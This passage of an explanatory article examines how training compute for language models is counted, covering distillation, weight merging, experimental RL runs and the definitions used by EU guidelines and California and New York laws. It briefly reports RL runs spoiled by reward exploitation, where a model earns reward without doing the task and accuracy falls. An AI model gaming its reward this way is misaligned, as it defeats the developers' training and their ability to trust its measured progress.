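Nemotron's reasoning teacher was trained largely on text generated by DeepSeek's V4 models, mostly DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pretraining V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra. Under a literal reading of the contribution total, all of that compute counts toward Nemotron's figure and more than doubles it. Other parts of NVIDIA's data came from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the literal total would be higher still.

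About 37 billion of the teacher's 40 billion SFT tokens came from V4 models. Generating that many tokens with V4-Pro takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, ignoring rejected answers and repeated examples. The outside model therefore adds 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if only text generation is counted, compared with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP otherwise, which is more than 2,000 times as much.

The larger figure is the compute that someone had to use before Nemotron could be trained in this way. The smaller one is the compute used for Nemotron in particular, which excludes V4-Pro's training because DeepSeek would have done that anyway. A contribution total is hard to interpret unless it lists outside teacher models separately from the developer's own. This problem doesn't arise for MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft trained without distillation from other companies' models.

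### Averaging weights instead

A developer can also combine specialists that share an architecture by averaging their weights, number by number. The specialists normally start from the same base as well, because averaging works poorly on models trained independently from scratch.

Averaging ten models with 10 billion parameters each takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly as much as training one such model on three or four tokens. It has a much larger effect on the total compute counted, because the released weights now descend from all ten specialists. In the example, the weight-lineage total becomes (60 + 35) × 10²¹ = 95 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 63.6 × 10²¹ under distillation.

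Distillation thus lowers the weight-lineage total by a third, even though the project used slightly more compute. A developer who had to report only that total would have an incentive to distil. The contribution totals of 95.0 and 98.6 reflect the real difference in compute much better.

There are also technical reasons to prefer distillation to merging weights. DeepSeek writes that distillation avoids the performance loss often seen with merging, and Xiaomi says that merging tends to trade one ability against another. Xiaomi's comparison across 12 benchmarks doesn't test this directly, because it compares the student with its teachers, not with a merged model.

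Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds nothing to the total, because the total already includes that run. NVIDIA saved Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights every 25 billion tokens during pretraining, tried many ways of averaging them, and chose an average spanning 500 billion tokens as its base model. The compute for the tests NVIDIA used to choose among the averages belongs in the development total.

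### One base, several models

The opposite problem arises when a developer makes several models from one base. NVIDIA released four sets of weights in the Nemotron 3 Ultra family: the base, the finished model, a compressed version of it, and a reward model NVIDIA trained from the SFT checkpoint. All four depend on the same pretraining.

There are three ways to count the compute of a shared base toward the models built from it. We can count all of it toward each model, divide it equally among them, or divide it in proportion to use. Suppose a base that took 60 units of compute yields a general assistant, a coding model and a small translation model, which handle 80%, 15% and 5% of customers' tokens. The first method counts 60 units toward each model, the second counts 20 toward each, and the third counts 48, 9 and 3.

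| Model | Own post-training | Full base | Equal split | Split by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20 | 80 | 40 | 68 |
| Coding model | 10 | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| Translation model | 1 | 61 | 21 | 4 |
| Sum | 31 | 211 | 91 | 91 |

Counting the full base toward each model measures how much training produced that model's weights. The translation model contains the results of 60 units of pretraining, and it would be no less capable if the other two models didn't exist. The weight-lineage total uses this rule, which is the right one for comparing models or judging what they might be able to do. However, the models' totals can't be added together to get the developer's compute, because they sum to 211 units and the developer used only 91.

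An equal split adds up correctly but makes each model's figure depend on how many variants share the base. If the developer released a fourth variant with one unit of fine-tuning, each model's share of the base would fall from 20 to 15, and the assistant's total would drop from 40 to 35 without any change to its weights. A developer could lower each model's reported figure by releasing more variants.

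Splitting by use is closer to how a business might recover the cost of an investment. It also suits questions about the energy or money behind each service. But nobody knows each model's share of use on the day of release, and the shares change as customers move between models. The coding model in the table is assigned 19 units, less than a third of the pretraining compute that went into its weights, so this figure is a poor guide to its abilities.

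A developer's overall compute can be calculated without splitting the base's compute, because counting the base once gives the correct 91 units. Shared teachers can be handled the same way. If the developer in the earlier example distilled a second student from the same ten teachers, the teachers' 35 × 10²¹ FLOP would count in each student's contribution total but only once in the developer's total.

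Models with the same family name do not necessarily share a base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash have different architectures, and DeepSeek pretrained them separately, on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively. Several products can also come from one model. Each of these two models offers three levels of reasoning effort from one set of weights, so its training counts once.

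### A model built on another company's weights

The base may also belong to another company, as when Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If 85% of Composer's total compute was Cursor's own work, as *Model Drop* reports, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5. For most models built on open weights, by contrast, leaving out the base would remove nearly all of the total.

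What the 85% means also depends on its unit. If it is a share of GPU-hours, and Moonshot's training ran at 30% utilisation and Cursor's at 10%, then Cursor performed about 65% of the operations. That is still most of the total, but Cursor's compute would be 1.9 times the base model's instead of 5.7 times.

Dividing Moonshot's training compute among all the models built on its base model isn't practical. Anyone can download the weights, and neither Moonshot nor Cursor can know how many other developers have trained models from them or how much people use those models. Of the three rules, Cursor could apply only the one that counts the base model's full training compute toward each derived model.

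Even then, Cursor depends on what Moonshot discloses. An outsider can estimate an open model's pretraining compute from its parameters and training tokens, but not the compute used for its synthetic data or its teachers. That compute counts toward Composer's contribution total as well as Kimi's. The compute for earlier versions of Composer also counts toward Composer's contribution total if they generated or graded training data for the new one. It doesn't count toward the new version's weight-lineage total, because Cursor started again from Moonshot's weights.

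## What are experimental reinforcement learning runs, and why are there so many?

The runs described so far gave a released model its weights, its training examples or its scores. Developers also do many RL runs that contribute none of these. They start some to test an idea, and lose others to crashes or faulty graders. The compute for these experimental runs normally counts only toward the development total, and developers often don't publish it.

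### Kinds of experimental run

| Kind of run | Purpose | What it leaves in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Measure the effect of one ingredient by changing or removing it | The choice of ingredient |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Find good values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment | The chosen values |
| Repeated seed | Repeat a recipe with different random numbers to see how much results vary by chance | Nothing directly, but more confidence in other choices |
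| Scaling run | Measure performance as compute grows and forecast a longer run | The recipe and length of the final run |
| Crashed or diverged run | Any of the above, or an attempt at the final run | Usually nothing, sometimes a usable checkpoint |
| Run spoiled by reward exploitation | The same, but the model learned to earn reward without doing the task | A repaired grader |
| Abandoned full-size model | Release | Lessons, and sometimes training data |

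Depending on its entry in the last column, a run may count in more than the development total. If an abandoned model generated training examples, its run also counts in the contribution total. If a later run continued from a crashed run's checkpoint, the crashed run also counts in the weight-lineage total, at least up to that checkpoint.

A sweep can easily use more compute than the run it is meant to plan. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 small models to study how the stages of training affect each other. To find out how long RL should last, they ran it separately for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 passes through 100,000 examples. Accuracy peaked at about 8 to 16 passes. The six runs took 63 passes in total, about four to eight times as many as a single run of the best length. Developers can use less compute by sweeping on a smaller model than the one they plan to release,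 but the best settings may differ between the two.

### A study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows how much compute such experiments can take. The researchers, many of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They give the sizes of the runs but not the total number.

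The researchers first compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. A run normally used 80 chips, 64 to generate answers and 16 to train, so 4,000 GPU-hours took about two days. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by reverting one choice at a time. Each of these tests used 16,000 GPU-hours, and the seven variants they name together used 112,000. In the largest runs, which used 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, they tried larger batches, longer answers and a bigger model. The longest run took 7,400 training steps and used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, although on newer and faster chips.

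The researchers wanted to predict the result of a long run from its early part. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the share of answers that were correct:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To get the data, the researchers tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems, with 16 answers to each. At the usual batch size of 768 rollouts per step, the model produced about one test answer for every five training rollouts. A count of training tokens would leave out these test answers.

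The predictions were good. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a curve fitted to the full 100,000 GPU-hours gave 65.5%. A power law, the type of curve researchers use for pretraining, predicted an implausible ceiling of 100% from the same early data. On Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

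However, these forecasts save only a limited amount of compute. Each curve applies to one model and one dataset, so it can predict the rest of a run from its beginning, but not a large model's results from a small model's. In the examples above, the researchers had to complete between a third and a half of the run before forecasting the rest. They also ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, where results were erratic. Comparing recipes this way therefore takes several thousand GPU-hours per recipe at this scale, and the forecast fails if the recipe later becomes unstable.

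If the 100,000-hour run had produced a released model, the whole project would have used at least four times as many GPU-hours as the final run. That ratio isn't typical of product development, because the project aimed to compare methods. A developer who adopts the published recipe can skip some of the comparisons. The measured shares for Olmo 3, an open model built for release, are better evidence of the ratio in product development.

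### Why RL needs repeated trials

One reason for the many runs is that results vary by chance. The researchers ran the ScaleRL recipe three times, and the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points, so they treated differences of less than 2 points as noise. All seven variants in the 16,000 GPU-hour tests had ceilings within that margin. The tests therefore used 112,000 GPU-hours without showing that any single ingredient raised the ceiling of the final recipe, though some made learning faster. Averaging over more runs is more precise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

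Small tests add more noise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on a test of about 36 questions, then 55.6% and 44.0% on two later tests with 500 questions. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, larger than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints. Verma also withdrew a claim that a 4-bit number format matched the quality of the usual 16-bit one, because the claim rested on a single run and repeated runs did not support it.

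RL is also very sensitive to its settings. Many recipes have a clipping limit, which restricts how much one update can raise the probability of a token. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, raising this limit from 0.26 to 0.27 with one common update formula lowered the fitted ceiling from 53% to 48%. Chance may explain part of the drop, because the 2-point noise margin comes from a more stable recipe. Even so, developers can't safely copy a setting from a published recipe without testing it. The published clipping limit for another formula, GSPO, worked poorly on the researchers' model, and they had to search for a better one.

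Another problem comes from using one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model. Given the same weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small differences distort what the model learns. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A change meant to speed up generation can also make the mismatch much worse. When Verma stored part of the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, about 40% of the generated tokens changed, and generation became 3% slower.

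The benefit of such a fix can depend on the rest of the recipe. The 32-bit fix made a large difference in the early tests, but little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers combined it with the other ScaleRL ingredients. It helped again on Scout. A developer who changes the recipe or the model may therefore have to repeat tests that seemed conclusive.

Finally, some improvements appear only late in a run. The table below uses the study's fitted curves for two batch sizes and assumes that both runs start at a 30% pass rate.

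| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a batch size of 768 | Pass rate with a batch size of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two at 4,000 or even 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Fitting curves helps only if the runs are long enough to show the trend of each curve.

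### How runs fail

Verma's book catalogues 21 failures in RL and related training, from work on machines with up to eight chips. The table lists some of them and when they usually appeared.

| Failure | What happens | Typical onset |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clipping limit for the formula | The calculation produces invalid numbers | First step |
| Entropy collapse | The model writes nearly identical answers and stops exploring | About 30 steps |
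| Full disk | Saved checkpoints fill the disk and the run crashes | About 80 steps |
| Reference drift | Reward rises while test scores fall | 100 to 300 steps |
| Memory leak | Memory use keeps growing | 200 to 500 steps |

One project in the book shows how such failures lead to more runs. Verma wanted to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first version, the model's answers shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps. The second version prevented this collapse, and the fourth was the first to give a stable reward signal. The fifth, which used more tasks, collapsed again at around step 20. The sixth ran stably for 146 steps, but the model didn't learn to solve the tasks, and Verma concluded that they were too hard for a model of that size.

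The compute that a failure wastes depends on how soon the developer notices it. If a share *p* of attempts fail, and a failed attempt uses a fraction *f* of a full run, then:

extra compute per successful run = *f* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If half of all attempts fail and the developer stops each failed run at step 30 of a planned 500, the failures add 6% to the compute of the successful runs. If the developer notices the failures only at the end, they add 100%. Reward exploitation wastes a lot of compute because the reward curve looks healthy, which makes the failure hard to notice early. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

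Stopping every doubtful run early isn't a solution either, because a run with a flat reward curve may be about to succeed. In Verma's experience, the training reward can lag 50 to 100 steps behind real improvement. Verma suggests adding 20% to 30% to a compute budget for failed runs. This may be reasonable for a recipe that mostly works, but it is far too little for a project like the bug-fixing agent.

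There are few reliable figures for how often each type of failure occurs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, collected 779 runs covering 16 types of fault, including empty answers, corrupted rewards, unstable updates and broken tool calls. But they caused the faults deliberately in 768 of the runs, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each type is in practice. Diagnosis was difficult, as their automatic system scored 86% at identifying the type of obvious faults but only 42% for subtle ones, on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. The system's attempted repairs helped in 46% of cases.

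Logs from ordinary experiments give a small sample of natural failures. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the outcome of every run that a general-purpose AI agent started while tuning a 4-billion-parameter model for four tasks. Of 28 runs, 5 failed, the agent cancelled 17, and 6 finished. The failed runs were 18% of the total but used only 2% of the GPU-hours, about 47 of 2,505. Most of the unfinished runs were working properly but didn't look promising enough to continue.

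### Does automated search save compute?

*LLMZERO* mainly describes a more structured system of the same name, which the researchers developed at Amazon. The system uses language models to search for good RL settings. One agent studies a run's graphs and logs, suggests new settings, and chooses a checkpoint to continue from. Another checks each run every 15 minutes and stops any that is unlikely to beat the best result so far. The search builds a tree of runs, and the final model comes from one path through the tree.

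Fang and colleagues compared this system with random search, which ran eight random combinations of settings per task to the end. The totals below come from their run logs.

| Task | LLMZERO search, GPU-hours | Runs in the winning chain, GPU-hours | Winning chain's share | Random search, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 10,013 | 2,383 | 24% | 4,543 |
| Biomedical questions | 6,646 | 2,427 | 37% | 5,203 |
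| Music theory | 4,159 | 1,766 | 42% | 6,830 |
| General science | 7,370 | 1,447 | 20% | 4,692 |
| All four | 28,188 | 8,023 | 28% | 21,268 |

The whole search used about 3.5 times as many GPU-hours as the winning chains. The true factor is slightly higher, because some runs continued past the checkpoint where the next run started. The chemistry chain includes a run that failed but left a usable checkpoint.

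The system stopped 36 of its 58 runs early, which the researchers estimate reduced GPU use by 40% to 60%. Automation reduced the compute used per trial, but the system also ran more trials and used more GPU-hours than random search on three of the four tasks, and a third more overall. It also found better settings, with test scores 1.1 to 7.8 points higher.

The general-purpose agent used less than a tenth as many GPU-hours as LLMZERO and scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower, a gap that could partly be noise. However, its language model fees were $3,545, compared with $48 for LLMZERO. At $2 per GPU-hour, the agent's training runs would have cost about $5,000. The total compute for developing a model through automated search should therefore include what the searching agents use, as well as the runs they start.

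These experiments don't show how much compute developers will use for automated search. The researchers capped the number of trials, but a company could use the savings to run more. I expect that to happen often, because agents also remove much of the staff time that limits the number of trials.

Reusing the results of one search could reduce the total. Fang and colleagues applied the sequence of settings that LLMZERO had found for music theory to the other tasks without a new search. These settings scored 58.3% on general science, compared with 58.5% after a full search, and did slightly better than a full search on chemistry. But on biomedical questions they scored 36.2%, well below the 42.6% from a full search and below the 39.0% from a standard recipe not tuned for the task.

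## What do laws and official guidance tell developers to count?

Most experimental runs contribute only a better choice of settings to the released model, and the guidance that mentions such runs lets developers exclude them from the count. There is less agreement about work that affects the model indirectly, such as training a teacher model or generating answers that a filter then rejects. The count matters because governments attach legal duties to compute thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York. The EU's AI Act defines the compute to count only in general terms, so developers depend on the European Commission's guidelines for the details. An industry brief and a study by outside experts propose their own rules, many of which agree with the Commission's.

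### Discarded branches and repeated arithmetic

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute is the oldest of these documents. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". This would exclude an ablation, a sweep or an RL run abandoned after a crash.

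DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case because DeepSeek discarded the weights of Dev2, the checkpoint from its reasoning RL, but trained R1 on about 600,000 answers generated by Dev2. Information from the branch therefore reached R1 as text, and it isn't clear whether the Forum would call that "explicitly included". The brief has no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or rejected answers.

The Forum also leaves out recomputation. To adjust the weights, a chip needs the intermediate results from when it first processed each token. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recomputing everything adds about 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6, which raises the number of operations by a third without making the model more capable. The standard formula excludes these extra operations. A hardware estimate excludes them only if its utilisation figure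 does, and some software reports a higher figure that includes them.

If a developer combines several models and then trains the result further, the Forum counts the compute of all of them toward one model. A chat model and a separate safety filter that were never trained together count as two models. When a developer makes many variants of one foundation model, the Forum suggests reporting only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months.

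### Two tests from a study for the EU

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a more detailed proposal in 2025. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting a computation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
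2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

RL rollouts pass the second test because the model generates them during training and its next update depends on them. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

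The second test leaves out material that a developer could easily reuse for another model. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers used DPO. They exclude the questions, answers and ratings, which could help to train other models. They include the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the answers, because these are useful only for training that model. The DPO stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the compute for the original model. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of such small items if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

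Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the Forum about discarded branches. They compare the lessons from failed experiments to those from earlier published research, whose compute nobody adds to a new model's total.

The study also recommends leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train the model that generates it. A developer who generates data and one who buys it would then have the same total, and nobody would have to work out which model wrote a given text. But the study acknowledges that Recital 111 of the AI Act is a legal obstacle, because this part of the Act's introductory explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

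For a frozen teacher, the study counts the teacher's scoring but not its training. For merged models, it counts the shared base once and adds the separate training of each specialist. For a mixture of experts built from existing models, however, it counts only the largest model, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would total 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the one for merging, since in both cases the released weights descend from all the models combined.

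### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that enforcement will be based on the guidelines, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

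The European Commission doesn't appear to have revised these rules in the first half of 2026. In May, its guidelines page still offered only the July 2025 text. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, keeps the 10²⁵ threshold and links to the same guidelines. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

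The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Developers use this definition to check whether a model passes 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. They use a broader definition, the cumulative total, to check whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

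The difference can be large for a model trained on a lot of synthetic data. Suppose generating the data takes 25% as much compute as pretraining, as Epoch AI estimates for phi-4. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, the model stays below 10²³ FLOP because the narrow definition leaves out data generation. If the developer repeats the recipe with 100 times as much compute, the total under the cumulative definition, which includes data generation, is 1.125 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk.

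The European Commission's general rule for the cumulative total is to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission also gives specific rules for synthetic data and combined weights.

If the synthetic data isn't publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded answers. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them to find the best 10. For a dataset the size of R1's and an acceptance rate of 10%, this adds about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

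The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts, but the general rule must cover them, since the model can't learn from answers it hasn't generated. The rule probably also covers rollouts that the training program skips because every answer to a question got the same score. As with the 90 rejected samples, the developer has to generate all the answers to identify the useful ones. The guidelines' formula for language models, the usual 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts.

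When a developer merges or averages weights, or starts from existing ones, the compute used to train those weights counts. Erben and colleagues state that a shared base model counts only once. The Commission doesn't state this, but counting the base several times would include operations that nobody performed.

### What the European Commission exempts

Developers don't have to include:

- generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
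- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed data experiments whose results the developer discards;
- training of parent models for distillation;
- training of auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions, which predict future scores;
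- recomputation to save memory.

The list gives examples, and the European Commission says that it may change as technology develops. The exemption for parent models has the largest effect on the pipelines described earlier. In its answers to common questions, the Commission confirms that the exemption also applies to a model that generates synthetic data. The student model's developer counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

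Under this rule, DeepSeek could leave out R1-Zero and the reasoning RL, because R1 inherited only text from them. It would count the 800K SFT, the final RL and, if the dataset isn't public, up to 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the data. The total is about 24,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours, or 16% to 30% of the known post-training work. The EU total is roughly the weight-lineage total plus the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

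Under the same rule, the EU total for Nemotron 3 Ultra would leave out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, which generated much of the text used to train Nemotron's reasoning teacher. The total might include the roughly 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP used to generate that text, but this is uncertain because the text trained a teacher and not Nemotron itself.

The exemption for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This could be confusing for a model like GLM-5, whose teachers were earlier checkpoints of the same model. The compute used to train those checkpoints should still count, because GLM-5 inherited their weights and the guidelines require developers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

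PPO trains a second network, the value function, which GRPO doesn't need. This training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, but the Commission exempts it. A PPO run and a GRPO run on the same number of rollouts would therefore have similar EU totals, although PPO uses much more compute. The exemption covers only the training of auxiliary models such as value functions and reward models, so the compute a reward model uses to score rollouts probably counts under the general rule.

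The line between rejected samples and failed data experiments is not always clear. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers, finds that a badly worded instruction made them all useless, then generates another 100 and keeps 10. The first batch looks like a failed experiment, so the developer would count only the second 100 answers. If the developer had kept even one answer from the first batch, all 200 would arguably count.

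Another difficulty is that the exemption requires an experiment to help "only through lessons learnt by humans". In the LLMZERO experiments, language models directed the search, and about 20,200 GPU-hours went into runs outside the winning chains. Read literally, the exemption wouldn't cover those runs, because no human learned the lessons. It would be strange for a sweep to count when an AI agent reads the results but not when a researcher does. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but the wording will matter more as agents do more of developers' research.

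The exemption for public data also creates an odd incentive, since as written it seems to let a developer lower its own total by publishing a dataset it has generated. The Commission exempts such data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

### One model, many versions

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, though smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the same developer later makes from that run counts as the same model. A developer who expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep monitoring the total, because later RL could take the model over the threshold.

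This definition is broader than the Commission's first proposal. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, a developer could have created a new model under the draft by modifying its own. Under the final text, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are versions of one model, because DeepSeek made both from V3-Base.

The guidelines don't explain how to add up the compute of several versions. In the earlier example of three models built on one base, the cumulative total is 91 units if it covers all training of the "model" in this broad sense, and 80 if it covers only the version with the most training. The lower figure fits the purpose of the threshold better, since the threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability and no version benefits from all 31 units of post-training. The exemption for parent models also suggests that the Commission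 doesn't want to count every branch.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission replaces this limit with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

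Cursor's Composer 2.5 would probably exceed the limit, since even the lower of the earlier estimates puts Cursor's own compute at 1.9 times the base model's. Composer's cumulative total would also include the compute Moonshot used to train the base model, because Composer started from that model's weights.

### Later training under the California and New York laws

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include "computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definition closely.

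Under these laws, a final RL run clearly counts toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by reporting pretraining alone. The base model's compute also seems to count when one company builds on another's weights.

The definition doesn't mention experiments, failed runs, synthetic data, teachers or rejected answers. The threshold concerns the compute with which a developer trained the model, so the most natural reading leaves out ablations and sweeps. A broader reading is possible, because the law lists what the total must include without stating that the list is complete. For example, it is unclear whether R1's total should include the compute for R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a preceding foundation model, V3-Base, which matches the law's wording, but R1 inherited none of R1-Zero's weights. R1 is far below 10²⁶ FLOP, but a larger model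 with the same kind of pipeline could be above or below the threshold depending on the reading.

Anthropic's compute figure for its 2026 models leaves a similar question open. It includes post-training and RL, as these laws explicitly require, but the laws don't make clear whether it should also include compute used for teacher models and data generation.

### The same work under each set of rules

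The table applies the rules to seven kinds of work. "Probably" marks an inference from the wording where the rule doesn't mention the item directly.

| Work | Industry brief | Study for the EU | EU guidelines (10²⁵ threshold) | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final RL run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rejected samples for an SFT dataset | Not covered | Excluded | Counts, unless the data is public | Not covered |
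| Training an RL checkpoint used only to make data | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Training specialist teachers for distillation | Not covered | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Training specialists and merging their weights | Counts if the merged model is trained further, otherwise unclear | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if people learn the lessons | Probably excluded |
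| Segment lost in a rollback | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Unclear | Unclear |

The clearest disagreement is over rejected samples, which the Commission counts and Erben and colleagues would exclude. It matters most when the acceptance rate is low.

It is unclear whether to count the steps lost in a rollback, because the Commission's general rule and one of its measurement methods lead to different counts. The general rule would exclude these steps because they contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, since restoring the old checkpoint erased their changes to the weights. The guidelines' hardware method would include them because it multiplies the number of chips by their total time in use. In the earlier rollback example, the 20% difference is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts.

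### Distilling or merging specialists

The Commission's guidelines can give very different compute totals for similar work, depending on how a developer combines its specialist models. The compute used to train the specialists counts if the developer merges their weights, but not if it distills them into another model. This comparison is an inference from two provisions of the guidelines, which don't discuss it themselves.

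Multiplying every figure in the earlier example of ten specialists by 120 brings it near the threshold. Pretraining then takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the ten specialists takes another 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Distilled | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Training of the specialists | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Student's training, including the teachers' scoring | 0.43 | – |
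| Compute performed | 11.83 | 11.40 |
| EU total | 7.63 | 11.40 |

The merged model exceeds 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, while the distilled model stays below that threshold. The calculation assumes that the teachers' scoring counts, which follows from the general rule. Leaving the scoring out would lower the distilled model's total slightly, to 7.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

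If a developer combined the specialists by SFT on their answers, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, the count would also leave out the specialists' training. The developer would have to count the compute used to generate the answers, including rejected ones, unless it made the data public. If few answers were accepted, generating them could add more compute than the teachers' scoring does in on-policy distillation.

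The exemption could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated pretraining compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only 3 × 10²³ below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the training of its specialists counted, about 760 billion tokens of rollouts across all of them would take the total past the threshold. Under the guidelines, that training doesn't count, so only the student's own post-training and the teachers' scoring could close the gap. The pretraining estimate isn't accurate to within 3%, so pretraining alone may have crossed the threshold.

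Erben and colleagues had warned that every definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to design systems that comply with its wording but not its purpose. There is no evidence that developers chose distillation to do this, and both DeepSeek and Xiaomi give technical reasons for preferring it to merging. Developers also can't rely on distillation to avoid the EU's rules, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

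## Should failed and exploratory runs be charged to a model?

Most official rules leave experiments out of a model's compute total, and the gaps between the rules let developers report less. Some researchers conclude that the total should cover everything a developer did to make the model. Others reply that people could learn little about the model itself from such a total. The two sides disagree partly because they want the total for different purposes, and partly about what a failed run contributes to the model that follows it.

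### The argument from gaming

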